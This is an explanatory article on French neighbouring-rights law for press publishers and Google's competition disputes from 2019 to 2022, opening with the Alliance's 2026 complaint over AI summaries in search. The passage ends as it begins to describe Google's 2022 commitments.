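# The French press alliance's August 2026 complaint against Google's AI summaries and the neighbouring-rights cases behind it

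## The Alliance, the press publishers' right and the competition authority's powers

On 11 August 2026 the Alliance de la presse d'information générale, a federation of nearly 300 French newspapers, announced that it had filed a complaint with France's competition authority about the AI summaries that Google began showing above search results in France in late July. eNCA's *French newspapers target Google over AI summaries* reported that the Alliance wants the authority to make Google respect commitments from 2022. Google made those commitments to end an earlier dispute over payment for press content. The authority can fine a company for breaking a commitment without proving a new offence, so much of the case depends on whether commitments written before Google added AI answers to its search engine also cover those answers.

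The earlier dispute began in 2019, when France gave newspapers and news agencies a right to payment from online services that reuse their articles. Google and the publishers have fought over that right ever since, mostly before the competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence (the Autorité). It has fined Google twice, for a total of 750 million euros. In *Rapport n° 720*, a French Senate report on the right, Laugier (2026) credits those fines with making Google begin to take the subject seriously.

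### The parties

The Alliance is a union of the trade associations for national dailies, regional and departmental dailies, and regional weeklies, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Décision n° 26-MC-01 du 8 juillet 2026* (2026). That decision ruled on the Alliance's separate complaint against Meta. Laugier says the Alliance covers 295 publications and 42 per cent of France's professional journalists. It negotiates with platforms and takes complaints to the Autorité on its members' behalf.

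Magazine publishers have their own union, the Syndicat des éditeurs de la presse magazine (SEPM). Agence France-Presse (AFP), a news agency, sells text, photographs and video to other media. French news agencies may not carry advertising, so a drop in visits to news sites hurts them mainly by reducing what their customers can pay. SEPM, the Alliance and AFP all asked the Autorité to act in the first case against Google, and it ruled on their requests together in April 2020.

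The Société des droits voisins de la presse (DVP), by contrast, is a collecting society. Publishers and agencies entrust their rights to it, and it licenses them in bulk, collects the money and pays it out. It has 409 members with 919 publications, and by its own count covers 55 per cent of the publishers' market and 70 per cent of the agencies'. Both DVP and the Alliance renewed agreements with Google in 2025, while some large dailies, including *Le Monde* and *Le Figaro*, have signed their own deals.

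Neither publishers nor platforms disclose what these agreements are worth, and DVP's totals are the only public ones Laugier could find. DVP collected 21.4 million euros in 2025, a little over 1 per cent of the French press's total advertising revenue that year, and 56.3 million over three years.

Google, the opposing party, comprises several companies in these cases. When the Autorité de la concurrence imposed the second of its two fines, in 2024, it held four of them liable: the parent company Alphabet Inc., Google LLC, Google Ireland Ltd and Google France.

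### The press publishers' right

French lawyers call the press publishers' right a *droit voisin*, or neighbouring right. Such rights exist alongside copyright and belong to people or firms that help to perform or distribute a work without being its author. Before 2019, French law gave them only to performers, producers of sound recordings, producers of video recordings, and broadcasters.

Newspapers could already rely on copyright, which their journalists transfer to them, but copyright applies to each article separately. The senators who introduced the French bill in September 2018 argued that an owner must prove originality for each infringement, and that nobody could do this for the millions of texts and pictures that search engines copy. A right over the publisher's whole output would remove that burden. The senators' memorandum is in the Ministère de la Culture's *Droit voisin au profit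 des agences de presse et des éditeurs* (2019), a collection of the law's preparatory documents.

The other reason was money. French press advertising revenue fell from 3.1 billion euros in 2012 to 1.6 billion in 2025, and a government study that the Autorité de la concurrence cites found that search engines' advertising revenue grew by 13 per cent a year between 2019 and 2024. These figures don't show that the reuse of articles caused the decline, since advertisers might have moved online anyway, but legislators in Paris and Brussels treated the reuse and the decline as connected.

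Article 15 of *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) is the European basis for the press publishers' right. It requires member states to give press publishers established in the EU the exclusive rights to reproduce their publications and make them available to the public. These rights apply to online use by "information society service providers", which include search engines and news aggregators. They don't cover private or non-commercial use by individuals. The rights last two years from 1 January of the year after publication, so an article published in March 2026 is protected until the end of 2028.

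Member states had until 7 June 2021 to adapt their laws. France's law of 24 July 2019 took effect well before then, on 24 October 2019 (Lebois, *La Legitimite du nouveau droit voisin de l'editeur de presse*). It added Articles L. 218-1 to L. 218-5 to the intellectual property code.

Under Article L. 218-1, press publishers and news agencies established in the EU hold the right. A press publication is a collection made up mainly of journalistic writing, which may include photographs and videos, and is published or updated regularly under a single title. Scientific journals are excluded. Article L. 218-2 requires an online service to obtain the publisher's or agency's authorisation before it reproduces all or part of a publication or communicates it to the public in digital form. Holders may license the right, transfer it or have a body such as DVP manage it.

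Hyperlinks and the use of isolated words or "very short extracts" need no authorisation. The wording of the exception for extracts matters because search engines normally show a snippet, a short extract of the page, next to each link. Neither the directive nor the French law sets a maximum number of words. The directive's preamble states only that courts and authorities should interpret the exception in a way that leaves the right effective. Under the French law's more specific test, very short extracts undermine the right when they replace the publication itself or spare the reader the need to consult it. On that wording, whether a twenty-word extract needs a licence might depend on how much of the story it reveals.

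In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council further limit the right by stating that it should not extend to "mere facts" reported in the press. The French articles do not repeat this limit. An AI-written answer may well spare the reader a visit to the newspaper, which weighs in favour of applying the right, while taking little from it except facts, which weighs against.

Article L. 218-4 deals with payment. The starting point is the revenue, direct or indirect, that comes from exploiting the publications, with a lump sum as the fallback where nobody can calculate such a share. The parties must take into account

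- the publishers' and agencies' investment in staff, equipment and money,
- the contribution of the publications to political and general news,
- how heavily the online service uses them.

Most of the money at stake depends on the word "indirect", because a search engine can profit from a news result without showing an advertisement beside it. According to the 2018 memorandum, it does so by attracting an audience, keeping users within its own pages and selling advertising on related services. The law gives no formula for calculating how much of Google's income counts as indirect revenue from news.

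Only the platform has the figures needed to work out the payment, so the same article requires online services to give publishers and agencies all information on how users use their publications, along with anything else needed to assess the payment transparently. Article L. 218-5 entitles journalists and other authors to an "appropriate and equitable" share of what their employers collect.

### Why the dispute went to a competition authority

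The 2019 law left a large gap because it required publishers and platforms to agree on a price without providing for what happens if they fail. Under the 2018 bill, which covered automated image-referencing services, an ad hoc commission would have settled how those services were to pay if no agreement was reached. The 2019 law also creates a commission, but it only divides the money between publishers and journalists and has no say over what Google pays. For example, it has fixed the journalists' share at 18 per cent for the Ebra group and 25 per cent for *Sud-Ouest*.

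In 2021, Italy gave its communications regulator the power to set the amount publishers are paid when talks fail. The French law of 2019 gave no such power to Arcom, the country's regulator for broadcasting and digital services. A bill to give Arcom powers over the press publishers' right passed the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, only in March 2026, and the Senate amended it in June.

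Publishers could sue, but Erwan Balanant, the deputy in charge of that bill, told a parliamentary committee that court cases are long and expensive and that platforms are happy to delay (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 26*, 2025). A case involving the social network X supports his point. In May 2024, a Paris court ordered X to hand over the data that publishers needed to estimate their payment. X had not complied by February 2025, and in early 2026 the court added a penalty of 30,000 euros a day.

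A lawsuit also does little about bargaining power. The press publishers' right allows a newspaper to refuse permission, but it does not force a search engine to buy a licence. If the newspaper refuses, the search engine can drop the extract, and the newspaper may lose readers. Publishers can tolerate that risk with a small aggregator but not with Google, which sends news sites more visitors than anyone else, so the right to refuse gives them little leverage over it.

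Competition law addresses this kind of imbalance. A company is dominant when it has enough power in a market to behave largely as it likes towards competitors, customers and suppliers. Dominance is lawful, but Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Article L. 420-2 of the French commercial code prohibit its abuse, including imposing unfair terms on trading partners and discriminating between them. In the press cases, the Autorité has added a less familiar theory, that a dominant company can also commit an abuse by using its power to get round the 2019 law. This theory brings a dispute over copyright payments under competition law.

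Going to the competition authority has limits. Balanant pointed out that the Autorité does not regulate any particular sector and could act against Google only under its mandate to punish anticompetitive practices. A complainant must therefore first make a case for dominance, which is presumably one reason publishers took X and LinkedIn to the ordinary courts. The Autorité's orders to Google and Meta have also required them to negotiate but have not fixed a price.

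### What the Autorité can do

The competition authority's quickest power is the interim measure, an urgent order it can issue before deciding whether a company has broken the law. *Article L464-1* of the commercial code allows this only if the company's practice causes serious and immediate harm to the general economy, the sector concerned, consumers or the complainant.

The courts have made the test stricter, and France described the result in a paper for the OECD's *Mesures Provisoires dans les Enquêtes de Concurrence* (2022). The complainant must also have filed a full complaint, with evidence solid enough to suggest that the practice is likely anticompetitive, and the practice must be the "direct and certain" cause of the harm.

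Two cases from the same paper illustrate the threshold for interim measures. Amadeus, a telephone directory service, obtained them in January 2019 after Google suspended some of its advertising accounts and its calls and turnover fell by 90 per cent. Plüm Énergie, an electricity supplier that accused the incumbent EDF of predatory pricing, was refused them in 2021 because it had been winning large tenders against EDF and could not show that its survival was in doubt. Between 2017 and mid-2022 the Autorité rejected about twenty requests and granted two, both against Google, in the Amadeus case and the press case.

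An interim order may suspend a practice or restore the earlier situation. The Paris Court of Appeal has held that these are only examples, so the Autorité may also order a company to do something new, such as negotiate. Any order must not go beyond what the urgency requires. Investigations took six months on average, according to the OECD paper. The Alliance waited nearly ten months for its order against Meta, from September 2025 to July 2026.

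A company under investigation can offer commitments to change its conduct. If the Autorité finds them sufficient, it accepts them for a fixed or indefinite period and closes the case without finding an infringement. Once accepted, the commitments are binding.

The Autorité's settled position is that commitments and orders must be interpreted strictly, which favours a company accused over conduct that its commitments do not expressly cover. But the Autorité has also held that compliance is more than a formality. It considers why it adopted the measure, and whether the company has circumvented it in a way that causes the harm the measure was meant to prevent. Google and the Alliance can therefore each rely on part of this position.

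The Autorité can enforce both instruments with fines. *Article L464-3 of the French Commercial code* lets it fine a company that breaches an interim measure, an order or a commitment, up to the same limit as for an abuse of dominance, which is 10 per cent of worldwide group turnover. Balanant put Google's 2024 turnover at more than 350 billion dollars, which would make the maximum about 35 billion. Late compliance also counts as a breach, and the Autorité can add a penalty for each day of delay. The fines go to the French Treasury, so the newspapers receive none of the money.

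A company can challenge all these decisions before the Paris Court of Appeal. It has ten days from notification to appeal interim measures and one month to appeal fines and commitments. It must comply with interim measures during the appeal unless the court's president grants a stay. Under the code, the court should rule on interim measures within a month, but it ruled on the Amadeus order nine weeks after the Autorité issued it, and on the 2020 press order after six months. It upheld most of both orders, but it reviews each measure separately. In the Amadeus case it struck out a requirement that Google train its staff, which it thought unnecessary given the rest of the order.

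## 2019 to 2020: Google's demand for free licences and the order to negotiate

On 25 September 2019, a month before the press publishers' right took effect, Google announced on its blog that it would stop showing previews of European publishers' content in France. Search results would keep the headline and link but lose snippets, photographs and videos unless the publisher told Google it wanted them. Google told the press the same day that it would not pay for this material. In its guidance for publishers, it added that anyone who used the new settings agreed to previews without payment.

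The change reversed a default. Until then, a publisher that did nothing found extracts of its articles in Google's results, and it had to instruct Google's crawler, the software that collects web pages, to leave them out. Now a publisher that did nothing lost them. To get them back it had to add tags, short instructions for the crawler, to the code of its pages. The Autorité de la concurrence, in *Décision n° 20-MC-01 du 9 avril 2020* (2020), described three:

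- "max-snippet" set the length of the text extract, from 0 (no text) to -1 (no limit),
- "max-image-preview" set the size of photographs, and its "large" setting allowed Google to show them at full quality,
- "max-video-preview" set the length of video clips.

A publisher that switched these tags on gave Google a free licence. No tag covered headlines, and Google went on showing them without asking or paying because it assumed that every headline fell under the law's exception for isolated words and very short extracts. The culture ministry doubted this, since the exception does not mention headlines and some reveal much of the story. AFP had no settings to choose, because Google shows the agency's photographs and reports through the pages of the newspapers that buy them. The agency therefore depended on what its customers decided.

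### Why almost every publisher agreed

By 24 October 2019, 28 of the 30 most visited news sites in France had installed the tags. The Alliance checked 199 sites in December and found the tags on 123. Few of the other 76 seem to have left them out on principle, since 87 per cent were sites of regional weeklies, many of which were still moving online or offered mainly scanned copies of the paper. *L'Humanité*, a national daily, had lacked the staff time to install them.

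Most publishers that accepted also gave Google broad permissions. According to a study by the trade publication Mind Media, 86.6 per cent of the sites that accepted set no limit on text length, 87.1 per cent allowed large photographs and 78.7 per cent allowed video of any length. Google had previously kept snippets to about 300 characters, and it now had permission to show whole articles without paying. The law was meant to help publishers but at first left them with worse terms than before.

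Google replied that publishers who set no length limit were trusting it to choose the length most likely to attract a click, and that it did not treat the tag as a substitute for a content licence. The Autorité thought Google's intentions mattered little once Google had obtained the licence. Publishers had written to Google that they were not giving up their claim to payment, but the letters did not lead to talks.

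Publishers that refused Google a free licence stood to lose traffic, because a result with an extract and a picture attracts more clicks than a bare link. Google acknowledged that a page that gets fewer clicks because it has no snippet may also fall in the ranking, which would reduce its clicks further. According to Google's data, users click on the first result 20 to 30 per cent of the time and on the fourth less than 5 per cent. Several publishers gave the Autorité figures for what they had lost, or expected to lose, without previews.

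| Publisher | Circumstances | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| *La Voix du Nord* | No previews, 24 to 27 October 2019 | About 33% of traffic from Google |
| La Dépêche group | No previews on 24 October 2019 | More than 50% of visits from search engines |
| Figaro group | Tests of links without photograph or description | About 50% of clicks, or potentially 25% of the site's audience |
| *The Sun* | Previews refused in France, 24 October to early December 2019 | 43% of clicks, 8% of page views, 9% of French users |

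These are the publishers' own numbers, and the two largest observed falls in regional newspapers' traffic cover a few days at most. *The Sun*, which held out for over a month, lost far more clicks than readers. The studies Google cited also point to smaller effects. When a group of German publishers refused snippets after a similar law in 2013, their daily visits fell by 8 per cent. An internal Google experiment found that snippets add about 7 per cent to the traffic Google sends to news sites. A typical publisher that refused would probably have lost much less than half its readers.

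But even a small loss of traffic was hard to accept, because some of the readers would go to a competitor. In Germany, the lost traffic moved to publishers that had allowed snippets, and one publisher gave Google a free licence after two weeks. The culture ministry described the French situation as a prisoner's dilemma. A newspaper that refuses Google a free licence loses readers to those that accept, and one that accepts while others refuse gains readers, so each does better by accepting, whatever the others do. Once they have all accepted, none has an advantage and Google pays nothing. The Autorité thought that acting together would not have fully solved the problem, since publishers would lose traffic even if Google downgraded all of them at once.

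### Google's market position and the suspected abuses

SEPM complained to the Autorité on 15 November 2019, and the Alliance and AFP followed four days later. All three asked for interim measures, so they had to show a probable abuse of dominance as well as serious and immediate harm.

The Autorité concluded that Google was likely to be dominant in the French market for general search. Google handled about 90 per cent of searches in France at the end of 2019, against about 5 per cent for Microsoft's Bing. A challenger would need to invest enormous sums in algorithms, storage and computing power. Google's size also helps it keep its lead, since more searches improve its results and more users improve its ad targeting.

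Google disputed that this dominance explained the publishers' consent. It estimated that search engines supplied only 31.5 per cent of news sites' traffic. The Autorité found the estimate weak because the sample of 200 sites included foreign newspapers and some sites that were not newspapers, and because Google had left out searches containing a newspaper's name. Adding those searches brought the share to nearly 37 per cent, and the Alliance put it at 45.3 per cent for its own members. Even on Google's figures, social networks supplied only 12.6 per cent, so a publisher could not easily have made up for lost search traffic elsewhere.

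The Autorité then identified three suspected abuses, without ruling finally on any of them.

*Unfair trading conditions.* A dominant company may protect its commercial interests, but only within reason. Google had in effect given every publisher a month's notice that it was ending their existing arrangement, and offered to continue without paying or negotiating. The Autorité did not consider it reasonable for Google to pay nothing for any publisher's content when it profited from that content and parliament had just created a right meant to give the press part of the profit.

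*Discrimination* usually means treating similar partners differently, but in EU law it also covers treating different partners identically. The 2019 law's criteria would produce different payments for different publishers, but Google had set a price of zero for all of them without applying those criteria.

*Circumvention of the law.* European courts have held that a dominant company can commit an abuse by defeating the purpose of a law without formally breaking it. French law lets publishers grant free licences, but Google had turned this option into a general rule that it would not pay. It had also withheld the information that the law requires platforms to share, and it had used whole headlines on the assumption that the neighbouring right never covered them. The Autorité suspected that these last two practices might breach the law's wording as well as its purpose.

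### Whether traffic is already payment

Google's main defence was that it already compensated publishers by sending them readers, from whom they could earn money through advertising and subscriptions. It submitted an economic study estimating that French publishers earned 149 million euros from the display of their content on Google, while Google gained 25 million. These figures appear in the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Arrêt du 08 octobre 2020* (2020), the judgment on Google's appeal. Google also argued that news made up a very small share of searches and attracted hardly any advertising.

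The Autorité replied that parliament had known about the traffic when it passed the law and had decided that the existing division of value was unfair to the press. A competition authority could not overturn that decision. The Autorité also thought Google was understating its gains. As the senators behind the law had argued, news attracts users and keeps them on Google's pages, where they also leave personal data. Some readers learn enough from the extract and never click, so only Google benefits. When readers do click, Google often earns a commission on the advertisements they see, because it also sells advertising space for newspapers. An internal Google study that found no revenue from snippets did not persuade the Autorité, partly because Google had refused to hand over the data and code behind it.

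Google argued that the neighbouring right does not oblige a search engine to buy a licence, and that the complainants wanted to force it both to display snippets and to pay for them. The Autorité accepted that free licences were lawful and that some content might deserve no payment, but it objected to a system in which no publisher could be paid for any of its content.

Google also argued that paying for snippets would violate the neutrality of its search engine, which it said never pays to index content. Its contracts with AFP undermined this argument. AFP sued Google in 2005, and Google settled in 2007 by agreeing to pay a lump sum and a share of advertising revenue for text extracts and thumbnail images. The two companies signed another contract on the same basis in 2010. Google also cited the German competition authority's 2015 decision on Google's response to Germany's law, but that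 authority had written that the analysis could differ under other national laws.

The Autorité found limits in the study behind the claim that publishers gain more from snippets than Google does, but it saw no need to settle the estimates in an urgent case, so it did not really refute the claim. If the claim is right, it is a good reason for a low price, and Google could have made that argument in a negotiation. But it doesn't justify setting the price at zero for everyone before negotiations began.

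### The urgency and the seven injunctions

French publishers' revenue had fallen by about 4 billion euros, more than a third, between 2007 and 2017, and they needed online income to replace lost print revenue. One deputy had called the new right a matter of life or death for the media. The Autorité judged the harm serious because Google's policy threatened the viability of publishers and agencies in a sector that democratic debate depends on. It judged the harm immediate because the policy was recent and took effect on the same day as the law.

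Google objected that nothing had changed, since it had never paid for previews, and that the press had been in difficulty long before 2019. The Autorité answered that the law had changed. It said Google had directly caused the harm it had identified, which was that publishers lost any chance to negotiate over the new right, regardless of the press's other problems.

On 9 April 2020 it therefore ordered Google to do seven things:

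1. negotiate in good faith with any publisher, news agency or collecting society that asked, over payment for all reuse of protected content on its services since 24 October 2019, following the law's criteria and on transparent, objective and non-discriminatory terms;
2. give them the information that the law requires platforms to provide;
3. keep displaying their content during the talks according to the settings they had chosen, and let those who had refused previews have them while they negotiated;
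4. conduct the talks within three months of a request;
5. make sure that neither the talks nor their outcome affected the indexing, ranking or presentation of protected content;
6. make sure that the talks did not affect its other business with publishers and agencies;
7. report to the Autorité within four weeks of the start of talks, and then on the fifth of every month.

The order was to last until the Autorité's decision on the merits of the case.

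The Autorité applied the first injunction to every Google service that reuses protected content, so that Google could not get round the order. The injunction also requires Google to make an actual offer, although the offer could be zero where the law's criteria justified it. The third and fifth address the threat that had made publishers accept free licences, since a newspaper that can lose its previews or its ranking by asking for payment is in a poor position to ask. The sixth prevents Google from recovering the payments through its advertising business or using the talks to push publishers into taking its other services.

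The Autorité granted only part of what the complainants wanted. It set the three-month negotiating period that the Alliance had proposed; SEPM had asked for a little over one month and AFP for six. The requests had also included an independent trustee to supervise the talks, but the Autorité relied on Google's own reports, with the option of bringing in outside technical experts. More importantly, the order, like the 2019 law, did not specify what would happen if good-faith talks produced no agreement.

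### The appeal

Google asked the Paris Court of Appeal to annul the order, or at least to change the first, third, fifth and sixth injunctions. It argued that France could not apply the right before the EU's deadline of June 2021, and that the law was unenforceable because France had not notified it to the European Commission as a technical regulation. The court rejected both arguments in its judgment of 8 October 2020. It held that the deadline was only the latest date for adopting the rules, and that a law that merely implements a directive needs no such notification.

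The Cour d'appel de Paris agreed with Google that the neighbouring right does not guarantee payment or oblige a platform to accept the licence a publisher asks for. But it held that a publisher must be able to ask for fair payment, which implies a negotiation in which the platform supplies the relevant information. Google had made this impossible by announcing a price of zero in advance. Google claimed to have been open to talks, but those talks had started after the complaints and concerned full articles for other Google services.

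The court also ruled that Google could not use the value of the traffic it sent publishers as a reason not to negotiate. Legislators had created the right because the value of this free promotion did not always cover publishers' spending on content. Like the Autorité, the judges left any full comparison of each side's gains to the later examination of the merits.

The judges also left open whether Google's snippets fell within the exception for very short extracts. They held that Google could not treat an exception as a general rule and apply it to all content without distinction, and that this was enough for an interim order. The judgment therefore gives little guidance on how much text a platform may show without a licence.

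The judges confirmed only one of the three suspected abuses, the imposition of unfair trading conditions. Because that was enough to justify interim measures, they did not examine the other two, discrimination and circumvention of the law. The appeal therefore left open whether a dominant company commits an abuse by defeating the purpose of the 2019 law.

The court upheld the obligation to negotiate but qualified one of the injunctions. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the injunction was not to prevent improvements and innovations in Google's services, as long as these did not harm the interests of the rightsholders concerned. The qualification seems to concern the rule on indexing, ranking and presentation, which might otherwise have stopped Google from changing the design of its results pages while the order lasted.

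On 7 October, the day before the judgment, Google announced that it now accepted the principle of paying for the press publishers' right and that its discussions with the Alliance could lead to an agreement. Its offer combined payment for the right with participation in News Showcase, a product it had just launched.

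## 2020 to 2021: the failed talks and the fine of 500 million euros

Google opened talks after the order of April 2020, but the three complainants, SEPM, the Alliance and AFP, went back to the Autorité on 30 August and 2 September. They accused Google of breaching the injunctions in the way it negotiated. Google was still contesting the order in court, but it had to negotiate in the meantime.

### Talks about a new product

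The publishers wanted a price for what Google was already doing with their work, such as showing extracts and photographs in search results. Google wanted to discuss a new partnership called Publisher Curated News, built mainly around Showcase. A publisher that joined Showcase had to select articles for Google to display and let Google's users read long extracts or whole articles. In return, Google offered a single sum that covered everything, including the neighbouring right.

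In some talks, Google also linked Showcase to Subscribe with Google, a service that sells newspaper subscriptions and keeps a percentage of the proceeds. A publisher seeking payment could therefore end up giving Google a share of its subscription income.

Nobody outside Google could tell how much of the single sum was for the neighbouring right. *Remuneration of related rights for press publishers and agencies*, the Autorité de la concurrence's announcement of the eventual fine, quotes two publications that raised the problem. *L'Express* complained that Google had given it no formula or data, only the information that there was an overall budget for French publishers in the programme. *Libération* asked how Google had arrived at its figure and got no answer. *Libération*'s contract mentioned only a global licence that included the neighbouring right.

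In September 2021, Isabelle de Silva, then president of the Autorité, told deputies that without a separate price, a publisher could not know what Google would still pay if the publisher later left Showcase (Assemblée nationale, *Mission d’information sur l’application du droit voisin*, 2021). She said the publisher would come to depend on a Google product for income it was already entitled to by law.

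Google maintained that Showcase was just a new way of displaying protected content. The Autorité disagreed because Showcase required new work and permissions from publishers and had not existed when the Autorité issued its order. De Silva also pointed out that Google had offered Showcase to publishers in countries with no neighbouring right. Google was evidently willing to pay for the product itself, so a French publisher had no reason to assume that a Showcase fee included much payment for the neighbouring right.

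Google had ordinary business reasons for wanting one package. De Silva acknowledged that Google was handling the subject worldwide and that any French agreement might set a precedent elsewhere, which probably explained some of its narrow readings of the law. The Autorité objected that publishers could not discuss existing uses alone, but it did not object to Google proposing Showcase.

### What Google left out

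Google also kept the basis for payment small by counting only the advertising revenue from search pages that showed press content. It left out all indirect revenue, as well as revenue from Google News and Discover, its feed of suggested articles. A search for news that showed no advertisement would therefore have earned publishers nothing. But the Autorité and the Paris Court of Appeal had both recognised that Google also profits indirectly from press content, through the users and data that content attracts.

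Google refused in principle to pay for content from the many publications without France's official certification for political and general news. The 2019 law mentions such news only as one factor in setting the payment, so it might justify paying a certified newspaper more than a leisure magazine. The Autorité thought the text so clear that it said Google had interpreted it in bad faith. By Google's own estimates, the excluded titles brought it more direct revenue than the certified ones.

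Google told AFP and the French federation of press agencies that agencies could not claim payment for their content when it appeared in other publishers' publications, and it kept to this position for almost the whole negotiation. This excluded most of what an agency such as AFP could claim. The Autorité replied that the law names agencies alongside publishers throughout, and that parliament had meant to reward whoever invests in producing the content.

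The data Google supplied had the same gaps as its offers. For most of the talks, it covered only Google Search and direct advertising revenue. Google provided figures for Google News and Discover a few days before the three-month deadline for the talks. Publishers asked for more data from the outset, but Google ignored requests that the Autorité considered relevant and legally justified. Publishers needed figures on indirect revenue to show that it was worth counting, and Google did not provide them because it did not count indirect revenue.

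### The agreement with the Alliance

On 21 January 2021, while the Autorité was investigating, Google announced a framework agreement with the Alliance, one of the complainants. DW's *Google, French publishers reach payment deal* (2021) described it as a European first. The agreement set general terms, and each newspaper was then to sign its own licence.

Neither side published the amounts, but Reuters obtained the documents, and NDTV carried its report as *Google's $76 million deal with French publishers leaves many outlets infuriated*. Google would pay 121 national and local publications 22 million dollars a year for three years. It would pay them another 10 million dollars in exchange for a promise not to sue over copyright claims during that time. Fees ranged from 1.3 million dollars for *Le Monde* to 13,741 dollars for *La Voix de la Haute-Marne*, a local title, and the documents did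 not show how they were calculated. Publishers that signed also had to take part in Showcase.

The largest newspapers had separate arrangements. According to one of Reuters' sources, the groups that publish *Le Monde*, *Le Figaro* and *Libération* had each negotiated about 3 million euros a year on top of the framework payments, partly by agreeing to sell subscriptions through Google. If that is right, the three groups' extra payments came to about half of what the framework offered all 121 publications.

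The 2021 total of 76 million dollars, or roughly 63 million euros, was also close to what Google had paid before the right existed. In 2013 it agreed to give the French press 60 million euros over three years, a sum that the press agencies' federation later described to the Assemblée nationale as insufficient. That money went into a fund for digital innovation which, Google France's Benoît Tabaka told the Assemblée, had nothing to do with neighbouring rights. The comparison is loose because the recipients and purposes differed, but there is little sign in it that the new law had raised the amount Google paid.

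The deal angered publishers outside the Alliance. Spiil, the union of independent online news publishers, said that Google had exploited the industry's divisions and that nobody could check whether the deal was fair while the formula stayed secret. AFP's chief executive, Fabrice Fries, welcomed the agreement but wanted similar terms for agencies, and AFP kept up its complaint. The Ministère de la Culture's *Accord entre l’Alliance de la presse d’information générale et Google* called the deal only a first step, because the neighbouring right belongs to all press publishers and agencies and binds other platforms too.

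Some publishers in the deal were also unhappy. Reuters' sources said that publishers had little choice, given pressure from their shareholders, and that some resented Google's refusal to disclose how much it earned from news.

The agreement soon stalled. In February 2021 the Autorité's investigators finished a confidential report accusing Google of failing to comply with the order. Rosemain (2021) reported in late June that no member of the Alliance had signed a licence under the framework since January, and that talks were in effect on hold until the Autorité ruled. Google had sounded more flexible in May, when Sébastien Missoffe, the head of Google France, said it was ready to negotiate with publishers outside the Alliance and that he was open to letting an independent third party see some of its traffic data.

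### Decision 21-D-17

The board of the Autorité de la concurrence heard the parties on 5 May 2021. Its *Decision 21-D-17 of July 12, 2021 on compliance with the injunctions* (2021) found that Google had broken four of the Autorité's seven injunctions.

The first injunction required Google to negotiate in good faith. Google breached it by steering the talks towards Showcase, counting too little revenue, and refusing to pay agencies and uncertified titles. It also breached the second injunction, which required it to provide information, by supplying incomplete data late.

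The sixth injunction was meant to keep the talks separate from Google's other business with publishers. Google breached it by tying payment for the neighbouring right to Showcase and, in some cases, to Subscribe with Google.

The fifth injunction protected the indexing, ranking and presentation of press content. Newspapers in Showcase would be more visible on Google's services than those outside it, although Google had not threatened to demote anyone. A newspaper that insisted on separate talks about existing uses therefore risked being less visible than competitors that accepted the package, much as it had risked losing clicks to them in 2019 by refusing a free licence.

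The Court of Appeal had qualified this injunction so that Google could improve its services as long as this did not harm the rightsholders in the talks, directly or indirectly. The Autorité therefore accepted that Google could launch a programme that made publishers more visible. Google breached the injunction by limiting access to publishers that accepted a total payment with no specific value for the neighbouring right. The Autorité considered the risk of losing visibility sufficient for a breach, because it gave publishers a strong reason to drop their demand for separate talks.

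The Autorité gave little weight to the agreement with the Alliance as evidence that Google had negotiated properly, even though one of the complainants had signed it. Google and the Alliance signed it after the three-month deadline, and the publishers had negotiated from a weaker position and with much less information than Google. The Autorité did not cancel the agreement, but said that its findings could justify a publisher's request to change or end its contract.

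### How the Autorité justified the fine

The Autorité treats any breach of an injunction as exceptionally serious. It considered this case worse because it saw a "deliberate, elaborate and systematic strategy" behind Google's failure to negotiate in good faith. In its view, Google had opposed the neighbouring right while the EU was still debating the directive, then tried to minimise the right's practical effect. It thought Google had used Showcase to shift the talks from payment for existing uses to a contract that brought Google new content and new subscription income. It also thought the strategy had delayed a law meant to help a struggling industry.

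De Silva told deputies that the amount also reflected earlier decisions by the Autorité and the courts, the size of the company, and the nature and economic scale of the breaches. She did not explain how these factors led to a figure of 500 million euros. Sebag (2021) reported in *Google hit with $593 million antitrust fine in war over fees* that the fine was the second-largest antitrust penalty on a single company in France at the time. It was nearly eight times the total value of the agreement with the Alliance.

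### What good faith requires

The Autorité also ordered Google to make a new offer to any of the three complainants that formally asked to reopen talks. Google had two months from each request to make the offer. After that it would owe 300,000 euros per complainant for each day of delay, or up to 900,000 euros a day. Two months of delay with one complainant would have cost Google about as much as a year of payments under the agreement with the Alliance.

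The Autorité specified what Google's offer had to contain to meet the duty of good faith. Google had to offer payment for its current use of protected content, on terms that complied with the law and the 2020 order. It also had to estimate all the revenue it earned in France from displaying such content, item by item, and state the share that came from the publisher or agency concerned. In an offer to *L'Express*, for example, Google would have had to price the extracts and pictures it was already showing and give the magazine figures to judge that price. Google could still propose Showcase, but as a separate deal that *L'Express* could refuse without giving up payment for existing uses.

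This duty of good faith governs how the two sides negotiate, and both could fulfil it and still disagree. The Autorité decided that indirect revenue counts but did not set the share publishers should receive. Someone still has to estimate, for instance, how much a reader's extra minutes on Google are worth and how much of that is due to one newspaper. De Silva told deputies that if talks remained too unbalanced, parliament might have to consider Australian-style arbitration or a fixed scale of payments like the French one for private copying. She thought it was too early for either.

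### Google's reply and its appeal

Google said it was very disappointed but would comply and adapt its offers. A spokesman quoted by TechCentral said the company had acted in good faith throughout, and that the fine did not reflect its efforts to reach a deal or how news actually works on its services. This was close to its 2019 argument that news is worth less to Google than publishers believe. The Autorité did not rule out that argument in its decision, but it required Google to support it with figures.

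On 1 September 2021 Google announced an appeal. Missoffe disputed several of the Autorité's legal findings and called the fine disproportionate to Google's efforts, according to *Google appeals 'disproportionate' €500m fine over French publisher negotiations* (Tobitt, 2021). He also said that Google was extending its offers to 1,200 publishers, clarifying its contracts and sharing more data. The appeal did not suspend the fine (Silicon UK, *Google Appeals $591m Copyright Fine From French Watchdog*), and Google paid it that year.

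Talks resumed under the threat of the daily penalty. By mid-September SEPM had made a formal request, which started its two-month period, and Google had given the Autorité further information on how it calculated payments. AFP and Google said publicly that they were close to an agreement, and signed a five-year one in November.

Google dropped its appeal in June 2022, when the Autorité accepted Google's commitments and closed the main case. Reuters' *French anti-trust body accepts Google pledges over remunerating news publishers* (2022) reported both. The fine became final without a judgment. De Silva had told deputies that the Paris Court of Appeal might have to consider which parts of the press the right covers, but the court did not rule on that question in this case because Google withdrew.

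## The commitments Google gave in 2022

The Autorité fined Google in July 2021 for breaching an urgent order issued in 2020, but it still had to decide whether Google had abused its dominance in 2019. On 3 December 2021 its investigators sent Google a preliminary assessment that raised the same three concerns as the order. Google could have contested the assessment and risked a finding of abuse, but six days later it offered commitments to change its conduct.

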